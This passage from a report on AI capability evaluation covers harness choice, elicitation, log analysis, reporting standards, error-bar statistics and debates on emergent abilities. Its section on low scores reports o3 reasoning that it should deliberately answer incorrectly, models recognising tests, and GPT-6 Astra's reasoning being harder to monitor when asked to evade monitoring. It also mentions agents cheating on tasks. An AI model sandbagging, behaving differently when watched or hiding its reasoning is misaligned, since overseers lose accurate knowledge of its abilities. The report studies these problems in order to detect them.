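The International Network distinguishes between marking answers and producing them. Testers should always mark every model by the same criteria. The purpose of the test determines whether they should also give every model the same prompts and settings. A standard harness makes models easier to compare, but an unsuitable prompt may hide what a model could do.

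A standard harness can also favour some models over others. Kirgis and colleagues note that further training by developers can reduce a model's performance in open-source harnesses, probably because that training uses the developers' own tools. A standard harness might then understate the capabilities of the newest models, which are the ones an early warning is about. Tuning the harness to each model reduces that risk but makes comparison with older models harder, since few people will put as much effort into tuning it for an outdated model.

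GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much scores can differ between harnesses. The benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both published on 3 September 2026 for the same semi-private set of games.

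The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which condenses a long session so that the model can keep working from it. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort and recorded the cost of each.

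| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At low effort, the choice of harness changed the score by more than 80 points. Across effort levels, scores ranged over 45 points with the Standard harness but only about three with the Provider Adapter. More effort didn't always help, since Astra scored higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. There is only one figure for each setting, so chance may explain part of that reversal, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between the harnesses. A larger budget can't explain the gap either, because the higher-scoring runs cost less.

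ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness compares providers on equal terms, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI says its own harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance, and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Both arguments are reasonable, but the Provider Adapter result is more relevant to a warning about what people could do with the model, because it was obtained with features that OpenAI designed for Astra.

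The size of the jump from earlier models is harder to establish. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, with the note about changed settings attached only to Astra. If the older model ran on the Standard harness, the improvement on the same harness was 55 points rather than 92, which would still be very large. But GPT-5.6 Sol might also have scored much higher with its reasoning preserved. In that case, it already had part of the ability, and the benchmark did not show it until Astra.

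Evaluators can settle such questions by running the old and new models on both harnesses. They should publish all four scores, along with the reasoning effort, the cost and the number of runs. The scores from the standard harness then show the trend. For a safety threshold, evaluators should use the highest score from a well-documented set-up that follows the rules of the test, because attackers can use whatever harness works best. ARC Prize has decided to report clearly labelled scores from both harnesses. OpenAI's launch table gives each model's maximum score across effort levels, which shows what a model can do at its best but can't be reproduced without knowing which effort level produced it.

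Searching for the strongest set-up can inflate a score. If a tester tries 20 prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, some of the gain will be luck. The International Network calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the questions into three groups, with two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for a final test that nobody looks at beforehand. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, that leaves only 10 to 15 for the final score, which is too few to detect small changes. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and builders with small benchmarks may do better to tune on similar tasks from elsewhere.

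### When a low score does not show inability

A model that solves a task fairly has shown that it can do it, but one that fails may still be able to do it under other conditions. The harness may have been unsuitable, the budget too small or the safeguards still active, or the model may have behaved differently because it was being tested.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Clues can include artificial file names, an oddly tidy problem or a question that resembles a well-known benchmark. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and the International Network asks evaluators to report such remarks with the results. But it warns that a model may be aware of the test without mentioning it, and that researchers don't yet know how to measure this.

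A model may also underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". From the score alone, this would have looked like ignorance of physics. This single case shows that a capability test can fail in this way, though not how often it happens.

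Reading the model's reasoning is a useful check on sandbagging, but it may become less reliable. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, though Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. Testers can also look for failures on questions much easier than others the model answers correctly, or give it the same task with and without clues that it is a test. A difference between the two versions would be strong evidence that the score is too low. Finding no difference is less informative, because the model may have noticed clues the testers didn't think to remove.

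Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability need more support than claims that it has one. A developer who wants to rule out an ability should test a version of the model without safeguards, try hard to elicit the ability, show how the score changes with the budget, and keep records that others can check for missed successes.

### Keeping and reading the logs

A log records what happened during a run. Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's log into the inputs (instructions, tools and settings), the execution (each action, its result and any reasoning the model wrote) and the outputs (the final submission and how it was marked). A pass or fail mark leaves out almost all of this, so an agent that fixed a bug gets the same mark as one that copied the fix from the project's history.

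Their main example is the airline section of τ-Bench, in which an agent must follow a company's policy while handling requests from a simulated customer. They examined results from 13 models and looked for tasks that almost every model failed, particularly those where stronger models did relatively worse. AI judges then read the full logs, and the researchers checked each suspect task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine the expected answer contradicted the policy, in eight the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the marking was faulty.

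The score in this study was the share of tasks an agent completed in all five attempts. The average score was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. Both averages correspond to about ten tasks, so the flawed half had contributed almost nothing. Even a perfect agent might have scored little more than 50%, a far lower ceiling than in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers looked for errors among tasks that models usually failed, so removing the faulty ones was bound to raise the average. The finding therefore depends on whether those tasks were really faulty, which Kirgis and colleagues checked by hand. They later learned that another team had already found many of the same problems.

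Logs can also help researchers check whether cheating has distorted a score. Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what behaviour to look for, making sure the logs contain everything needed to judge it, checking the labels against human judgements, and then comparing how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If agents attempt forbidden shortcuts almost only in failed runs, the shortcuts have not raised the score much. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed procedure, with sample code for Inspect Scout, a log analysis tool.

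One objection is that agents' logs are too long for people to read, so evaluators give them to AI judges, which may also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than completing a long task, and that evaluators can learn more from reading a few logs carefully than from additional runs. Their argument is convincing for simple questions, such as whether an agent opened a file of answers, but weaker for questions about a model's intentions, on which human reviewers may also disagree.

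The record may also have gaps. ARC Prize can't see the hidden reasoning that its Provider Adapter harness preserves between requests, so the set-up that produced Astra's best score is harder for outsiders to examine than the one that produced 62.7%. A developer could give an independent evaluator access to that reasoning under confidentiality terms, which would be especially valuable when a result is close to a threshold.

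### What to publish, and what the standards require

In 2024 few benchmarks came with enough material to repeat their results easily. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results, and another four had a script for only some of them. Fourteen reported neither repeated runs nor any statistical uncertainty. Implementation averaged 6.1 on a 15-point scale, the lowest of any stage scored. MMLU, which developers still used widely at the time, came last overall. The assessment covers only public benchmarks and doesn't judge whether a test measures what its builders claim, so a benchmark could meet most of the criteria and still be a poor early warning.

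Epoch AI adopted a more open practice soon afterwards. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes storing the prompt, answer and score for every question and displaying them in a public log viewer. Visitors have to pass a test that keeps out bots, which reduces the risk that the questions end up in training data. Epoch AI also linked each run internally to the exact version of the code behind it. The code it shared publicly could differ slightly at the time, but it planned to release the exact versions. Outsiders can use these records to re-mark the answers without paying for new runs, or as a clear starting point for repeating a test.

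Tests of dangerous knowledge are harder to report openly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, developers should report the exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation methods, number of runs, measures of uncertainty and how answers were marked. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer should show it to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI had changed ProtocolQA, a published biology test, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 report. The new version may be more realistic, but readers can't compare its scores with earlier ones unless they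 know about the change.

Several of STREAM's requirements are particularly useful for early warning. Developers should state which results would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, predict how models will perform in the near future, and report how long they had to interpret the results before releasing the model. These details would let readers check later whether a warning was correct and whether it left enough time to act. However, STREAM assesses only how well a test is reported, so a developer could earn full credit for fully describing a weak test. Version 1 also covers only chemistry and biology, although McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly simple to extend to fields such as cybersecurity.

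*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, proposes making high-level findings and public benchmark results available to everyone, sharing detailed methods and threat models within trusted networks, and keeping private datasets and specific vulnerabilities confidential. This is a sensible way to limit the spread of dangerous information, but only members of those networks would receive many of the details needed to repeat a test. Independent publication can partly make up for this. For example, SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks before release, has published some of its reports separately from the developers'.

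Official guidance is still unsettled. NIST's voluntary draft guide, AI 800-2, covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. In its comments on the draft, Princeton University argued that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective. The International Network's guide, which builds on AI 800-2, still linked to the initial draft in July 2026. That guide is also non-binding, and it leaves the interpretation of results and most problems specific to testing agents to other documents.

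The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further than a recommendation. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories' model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. But a developer could demonstrate reproducibility to a regulator or a chosen evaluator without publishing the logs, and other researchers would still be unable to repeat the test.

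## Measuring how much a score varies by chance

An evaluator who sees a score rise from 10% to 18% has to work out how often a rise that large would occur if the model had not improved.

### Two kinds of chance

A benchmark's items are a sample of the tasks its builders could have written, and a model may do better on one sample than on another. Chance also enters when the model answers, because it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adds the two sources together. For an average over n independent items,

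Var(score) = [Var(x) + E(σ²)] / n

where x is the model's expected mark on an item, so that Var(x) reflects how much difficulty differs between items, and E(σ²) is the average variance between answers to the same item. If marks are right or wrong and the model answers each item once, the standard error of a proportion covers both sources:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

On a large test, about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For scores of 10% and 18% on 100 items each, it is 4.9 percentage points, so the rise is about 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. With 400 items each, the same rise is about 3.3 standard errors, which chance would produce about one time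 in a thousand.

The larger test also misses fewer real improvements. Suppose the evaluator raises the alarm only when chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. If the true rate had risen from 10% to 18%, the evaluator would raise the alarm about 37% of the time with the 100-item test and about 91% of the time with the 400-item test.

Whether the choice of questions counts as a source of error depends on what the score is used to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which evaluators often conflate. In Executive Gov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance across a broader population of similar questions. Early warning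 needs generalized accuracy, because an attacker's tasks will not be the ones on the test.

### Repeating the run

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary between runs. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses to make six agents, and ran each agent ten times at each of two temperature settings on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. An agent's lowest and highest scores at the same temperature differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, where Qwen3-32B ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% in one harness.

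Small differences early in a run can change its outcome. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the task.

Lowering the temperature can also change the ability being tested, so Miller advises against doing it just to reduce noise. For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same harness.

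An error bar based only on repeated runs is too small for generalized accuracy. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula for a proportion gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run, which combines the variation between runs with the variation from the choice of tasks. Since the squares of the two add, the choice of tasks contributes about 1.5 points, and more runs on the same 500 tasks would not reduce that part.

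The sample sizes that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend have the same limit. At the typical spread they observed, an evaluator needs about nine runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement. That many runs can show which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but that agent might not be better on 500 others.

With few tasks, one odd run can create an apparent lead. Jarmak describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054, largely because of a 0.300 advantage on a single task. After three new runs of each configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task disappeared.

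### Comparing two models on the same items

Running both models on the same items removes much of the variation in difficulty, since models tend to find the same items hard. The standard error of the difference becomes

SE(A − B) = √[SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B]

where r is the correlation between the two models' marks, item by item. The higher the correlation, the smaller the difference an evaluator can detect.

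*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports how far apart two models' scores must be to reach the 5% significance level on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a difference of about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the noise left after pairing usually came more from variation in the models' answers than from the choice of questions, which is why averaging helps so much.

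When items are marked right or wrong, Jarmak recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one model solved and the other did not. In the earlier example, the score rose from 10% to 18% on 100 items. If the new model solved everything the old one did and eight more items, chance would produce a result at least this lopsided only 0.8% of the time. If it gained 13 items and lost five, the figure is about 10%. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so evaluators need the mark for every item to tell them apart.

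### Related items

These formulas assume that every item adds independent evidence. But a reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get most of them wrong. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding the products of deviations within each group:

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

Here s_ic is the mark on item i in group c, and s̄ is the average mark. When marks in a group tend to be high or low together, the added sum is positive and the standard error grows. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one.

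Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows what this costs in a mathematics test that turns each school question into a template with many variants. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2. The usual summary of the loss is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 7.7. The 100 problems from ten templates were therefore worth only about 13 independent ones. Tasks from the same software project resemble each other much less. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

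Correcting for clusters after the test works badly when there are few of them. Qiu resampled whole clusters, a common alternative to Miller's formula, to build intervals that should contain the true score 95% of the time. The intervals contained it 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects. Earlier results can make up for having few clusters. From ten randomly chosen submissions to SWE-bench Verified, Qiu predicted the typical loss of precision for the other 119 to within 3%, except when all the tasks came from one project.

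### Very small tests

Tests of dangerous abilities often have few items because experts have to write them. The rule of 1.96 standard errors is unreliable for such small tests because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples approximately follow a normal curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true success rates. Even with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula is least reliable when a model fails every item, because p is then zero and the standard error is also zero, as if the result were certain.

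Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, both of which take a few lines of standard software. For a model that fails all n items, an exact upper bound is also easy to calculate. It is the true rate u at which n independent failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 0 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 26%, so the result does not rule out a model that succeeds one time in four. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 attempts without a success.

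Comparisons between small samples are just as weak. If one model solves 3 of 10 tasks and another solves 6 of 10, the 95% Wilson intervals run from 11% to 60% and from 31% to 83%. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, shows that chance would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. Pairing the results by task still leaves the evidence weak. Even if the second model solved all three tasks that the first did, chance would make the three differences all favour the same model 25% of the time under McNemar's test. The second score is twice the first, but the evaluator can conclude neither that the second model is better nor that the two are equal.

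### Choices that the standard error leaves out

A standard error reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. When an AI judge marks the answers, the score also depends on which model is the judge and how its instructions are worded. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring such factors made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications, one of them on safety. Adding test items makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows while the error from the choice of judge remains.

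Decisions made during the analysis can matter as much. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited his own ranking of eight models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt. He had tested some combinations of prompt and model in more than one round and had to decide which results to keep. His headline figure, the share of combinations with perfectly consistent results, was 27.6% if he preferred the rounds with larger budgets and 20.5% if he preferred the earliest rounds. Both rules were defensible, but he had used the earliest-round rule without recording it. The choice also changed the results of four of the eight models.

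Sarkar also recalculated the ranking on random resamples of the prompts. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of them, while the top two each kept their place in only 68%. The audit covers one specialised task, so it can't show how common such problems are. As with cheating, the safeguard is to fix the rule before the run and report the score under each reasonable alternative.

### Watching many tests

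An evaluator who follows many benchmarks will see some of them jump by chance. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Sarkar's ranking of eight models allows 28 pairwise comparisons. He did not correct for the number of comparisons because he had not designed the study to support them.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each is allowed a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the chance of at least one false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. A difference must then reach about 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. The rise from 10% to 18% on 400 items would still meet this threshold. But to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given improvement, each test needs about 1.9 times as many items.

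Evaluators can instead retest every alarm on fresh items. Two independent tests at 5% also give a 0.25% false-alarm rate, and only the benchmarks that raised an alarm need fresh items. But requiring both tests to agree misses more real improvements. If each test detects a real improvement 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. The better choice depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss.

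### Choosing the numbers of items and runs

The evaluator should begin with δ, the smallest improvement that would change a decision. Miller's formula then gives the number of independent items for a paired comparison:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K] / δ²

In this formula, ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' expected marks, σ_A² and σ_B² are each model's variance between answers to the same item, averaged over items, and K is the number of runs. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the first factor is about 7.85. In Miller's example, where ω² is 1/9 and the answers do not vary, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 items.

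Extra runs reduce only the part of the variance that comes from the answers. With 198 questions and answer variances of 1/6, Miller calculates that going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of runs would lower it only to 6.6. When suitable items are plentiful, it is therefore better to spend the budget on more items than on repeated runs. When items are expensive, the cheapest design uses about

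K = √[(σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω² × c_item/c_run]

runs, where c_item is the cost of making an item and c_run is the cost of one attempt at it by both models. With Miller's variances, if an item costs 12 times as much as a pair of attempts, K is 6. Detecting an eight-point improvement then takes about 205 items, compared with 545 for a single run, and costs roughly half as much. Jarmak recommends at least three runs in any case, so that one unusual run can't decide the result.

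The evaluator can estimate the variances from a pilot or from earlier models. If the items come in groups, the evaluator should multiply n by the design effect, estimating ρ from the differences between the models. If there are many tests, the formula should also use the stricter error rate. If the budget is too small for the required number of items, the evaluator should solve for δ instead and publish it before the run, so that nobody takes a flat score as evidence against an improvement too small for the test to detect.

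## Telling a sudden gain from an effect of the metric

Some scoring rules turn steady improvement into a jump, so a score can rise by far more than chance would produce without a sudden change in the model. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the recorded jumps are due to scoring rules.

### The original jumps

Wei and colleagues plotted eight tasks on which scores for models from five families stayed near chance and then rose. Four of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a crowdsourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks: arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. GPT-3's arithmetic began to improve at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, and LaMDA's at about 10²³, five times as much. The eight also included MMLU and Word in Context. On TruthfulQA, whose builders chose questions that GPT-3 got wrong, even the largest GPT-3 did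 no better than chance, while the largest Gopher scored more than 20% above it. The last task was to learn a concept, such as a compass direction, from a grid drawn in text, and only the largest GPT-3 managed it.

Wei and colleagues noted that the scoring rule might partly explain the sudden gains. If a long answer earns credit only when it matches the correct one exactly, a model can improve gradually without its score rising. They also measured the loss on the correct answer for six BIG-Bench tasks, and it improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because several of the jumps were on classification tasks, which have no long answer to match, and because the loss did not let them predict the scale at which a score would rise.

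### How steady improvement becomes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a mathematical model. Suppose an answer has L steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right only if every step is, so

P(whole answer right) = p × p × … × p = p^L

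To get a sum right, a model must get every digit of the answer right. If a model with N parameters has a loss per token of ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative, then its chance of getting one token right is p = e^(−ℓ(N)), and its chance of getting L tokens right is e^(−Lℓ(N)). Both probabilities change smoothly as the model grows, but the chance of getting L tokens right stays close to zero for much longer and then climbs steeply.

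| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of 5 | Log-probability of the whole 5-step answer | Whole answer right, 5 steps | Whole answer right, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | −1.8 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 59% | 12% |

A metric that gives partial credit, as in the second column, rises by the same amount each time. The log-probability, the natural logarithm of the chance of getting the whole answer right, also rises fairly evenly. The all-or-nothing score for five steps gains 14 points and then 42. Its slope is Lp^(L−1), so one extra percentage point in p adds about 0.3 points to the score when p is 0.5 and about 3.3 when p is 0.9. The rise comes later in longer tasks. With 20 steps, the score is only 12% when p is 0.9 and would rise to 67% if p increased to 0.98.

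The assumption that errors are independent is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that misunderstands a problem tends to get several steps wrong, so its errors are concentrated in fewer answers, and more answers are entirely correct than p^L implies. This makes the curve less steep but doesn't change its general shape.

Multiple-choice questions can produce a jump even when they don't require multiple steps. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.33 and a wrong one 0.35, and its successor gives them 0.35 and 0.33. The score on that question goes from zero to one, although the probabilities have hardly changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with scale and the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold. A whole benchmark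 jumps this way only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same scale. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the average score rises gradually.

### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match scores on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. This distance is roughly L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

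The small models also scored zero partly because the tests were small. If p is 0.3, a model gets 0.24% of five-step answers right, and on 100 questions it will score zero 78% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every model scored above chance, even when scored by exact match.

They next examined which of BIG-Bench's metrics produced jumps. By an automatic measure of abruptness, at most 5 of the 39 did. In Wei's own hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, two metrics accounted for more than 92%: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives one point if the correct option has the highest probability. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-Bench's tasks used those two metrics, because a widely used metric will have more jumps of every kind. More direct evidence came from LaMDA, whose jumps on multiple-choice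 tasks disappeared when the researchers replaced the grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities the model assigns.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One family of networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Counting only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff made the ability seem to appear suddenly. Requiring a network to classify every handwritten character in a set correctly had the same effect. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models.

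The mirage claim is stronger in Schaeffer's quoted remarks than in the paper. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, quotes him as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes the argument to be that if people call an ability emergent because nobody could predict it, the label no longer fits once a continuous metric makes it predictable. On that reading, the sharp metric is still a legitimate way to score the task.

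### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

One reply is that some jumps remain under continuous metrics when researchers compare models by pre-training loss instead of size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, did this for more than 30 models with the same architecture, trained on the same body of text. A small model trained for longer can reach the same loss as a larger one, and models with the same loss performed about equally well on the study's 12 datasets.

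On eight of the datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave to the correct option, and by the Brier score. Performance on both measures rose above chance only after the loss had passed the same point.

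The Brier score had also been improving before that point, but for an uninteresting reason. With four options, it is

(p₁ − 1)² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²

where p₁ is the probability of the correct option, and lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75 without knowing anything. Before the threshold, the models were moving towards 0.75 from above, which means they were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right. Du and colleagues make a similar objection to scoring multiple-choice questions by the probability of the correct answer's text alone, since the wrong answers may be becoming more likely too. A smooth metric is therefore not automatically a better one, and the smooth LaMDA curves need the same check against the score of a model that merely guesses.

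This evidence is stronger than a set of exact-match curves, but the continuous metrics covered only two multiple-choice exams. Scores also rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping, though extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would still have failed to predict the rise. The threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to another developer's models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. The general pattern has some support from *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), in which models of different sizes learned to resume a sequence from earlier in their input at about the same loss, except for the smallest model in one set-up.

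Theory also gives a reason to expect some real thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric would not give a shallower model this ability. Because the problem is artificial, it shows that real thresholds can exist but not how many jumps on ordinary benchmarks come from them.

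### Chance during training

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful models changed gradually. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would usually have seen only the jump.

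Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the groups did not come from exact-match scoring.

They found the same split with a real language model. They reset the final layers of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to random values 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. At 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. The copies near zero had not learned to reply in the multiple-choice format, so much of the apparent jump in knowledge was a jump in following that format. An evaluator could have discovered this by reading the answers.

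These results complicate the argument from pre-training loss. The training losses of the 80 copies formed one smooth cluster even though their MMLU results formed two, so the loss did not show which copies had the ability. Both findings can be true if the loss indicates roughly when an ability becomes learnable, but whether a particular model near that point has learned it depends on chance.

If that also holds for large models, it is a serious problem for early warning. Suppose that 30% of training runs at a given size would produce a dangerous ability. A developer who trains one model has a 70% chance of missing it, and would need to train nine to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Nobody trains a frontier model nine times for a safety test. But the evidence comes from small models and partly reset ones, and the cost kept Zhao and colleagues from training large models repeatedly.

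### Sudden learning inside small models

Small models need little enough compute that researchers can examine them throughout training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines Pythia, a set of open models with many saved copies, or checkpoints, from each training run. It covers five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string of digits. The probability it gave the correct digit stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of this rise varied from seed to seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned it.

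Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause of the jump. In a transformer, components called attention heads determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when predicting the next one. The researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the model had learned something specific in that interval.

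A plot of probability can exaggerate a jump because a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 is barely visible. But when the researchers plotted the loss on a separate artificial task, they found the same long plateaus and sudden drops. They caution that their tasks are simple and the results may not extend to larger models or more sophisticated abilities.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a sudden change in a model with only 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. The evidence is weaker because it relies on measures such as the number of correctly spelled words. A word is correct only if all its letters are, so steady improvement in predicting letters could produce much of the sudden change.

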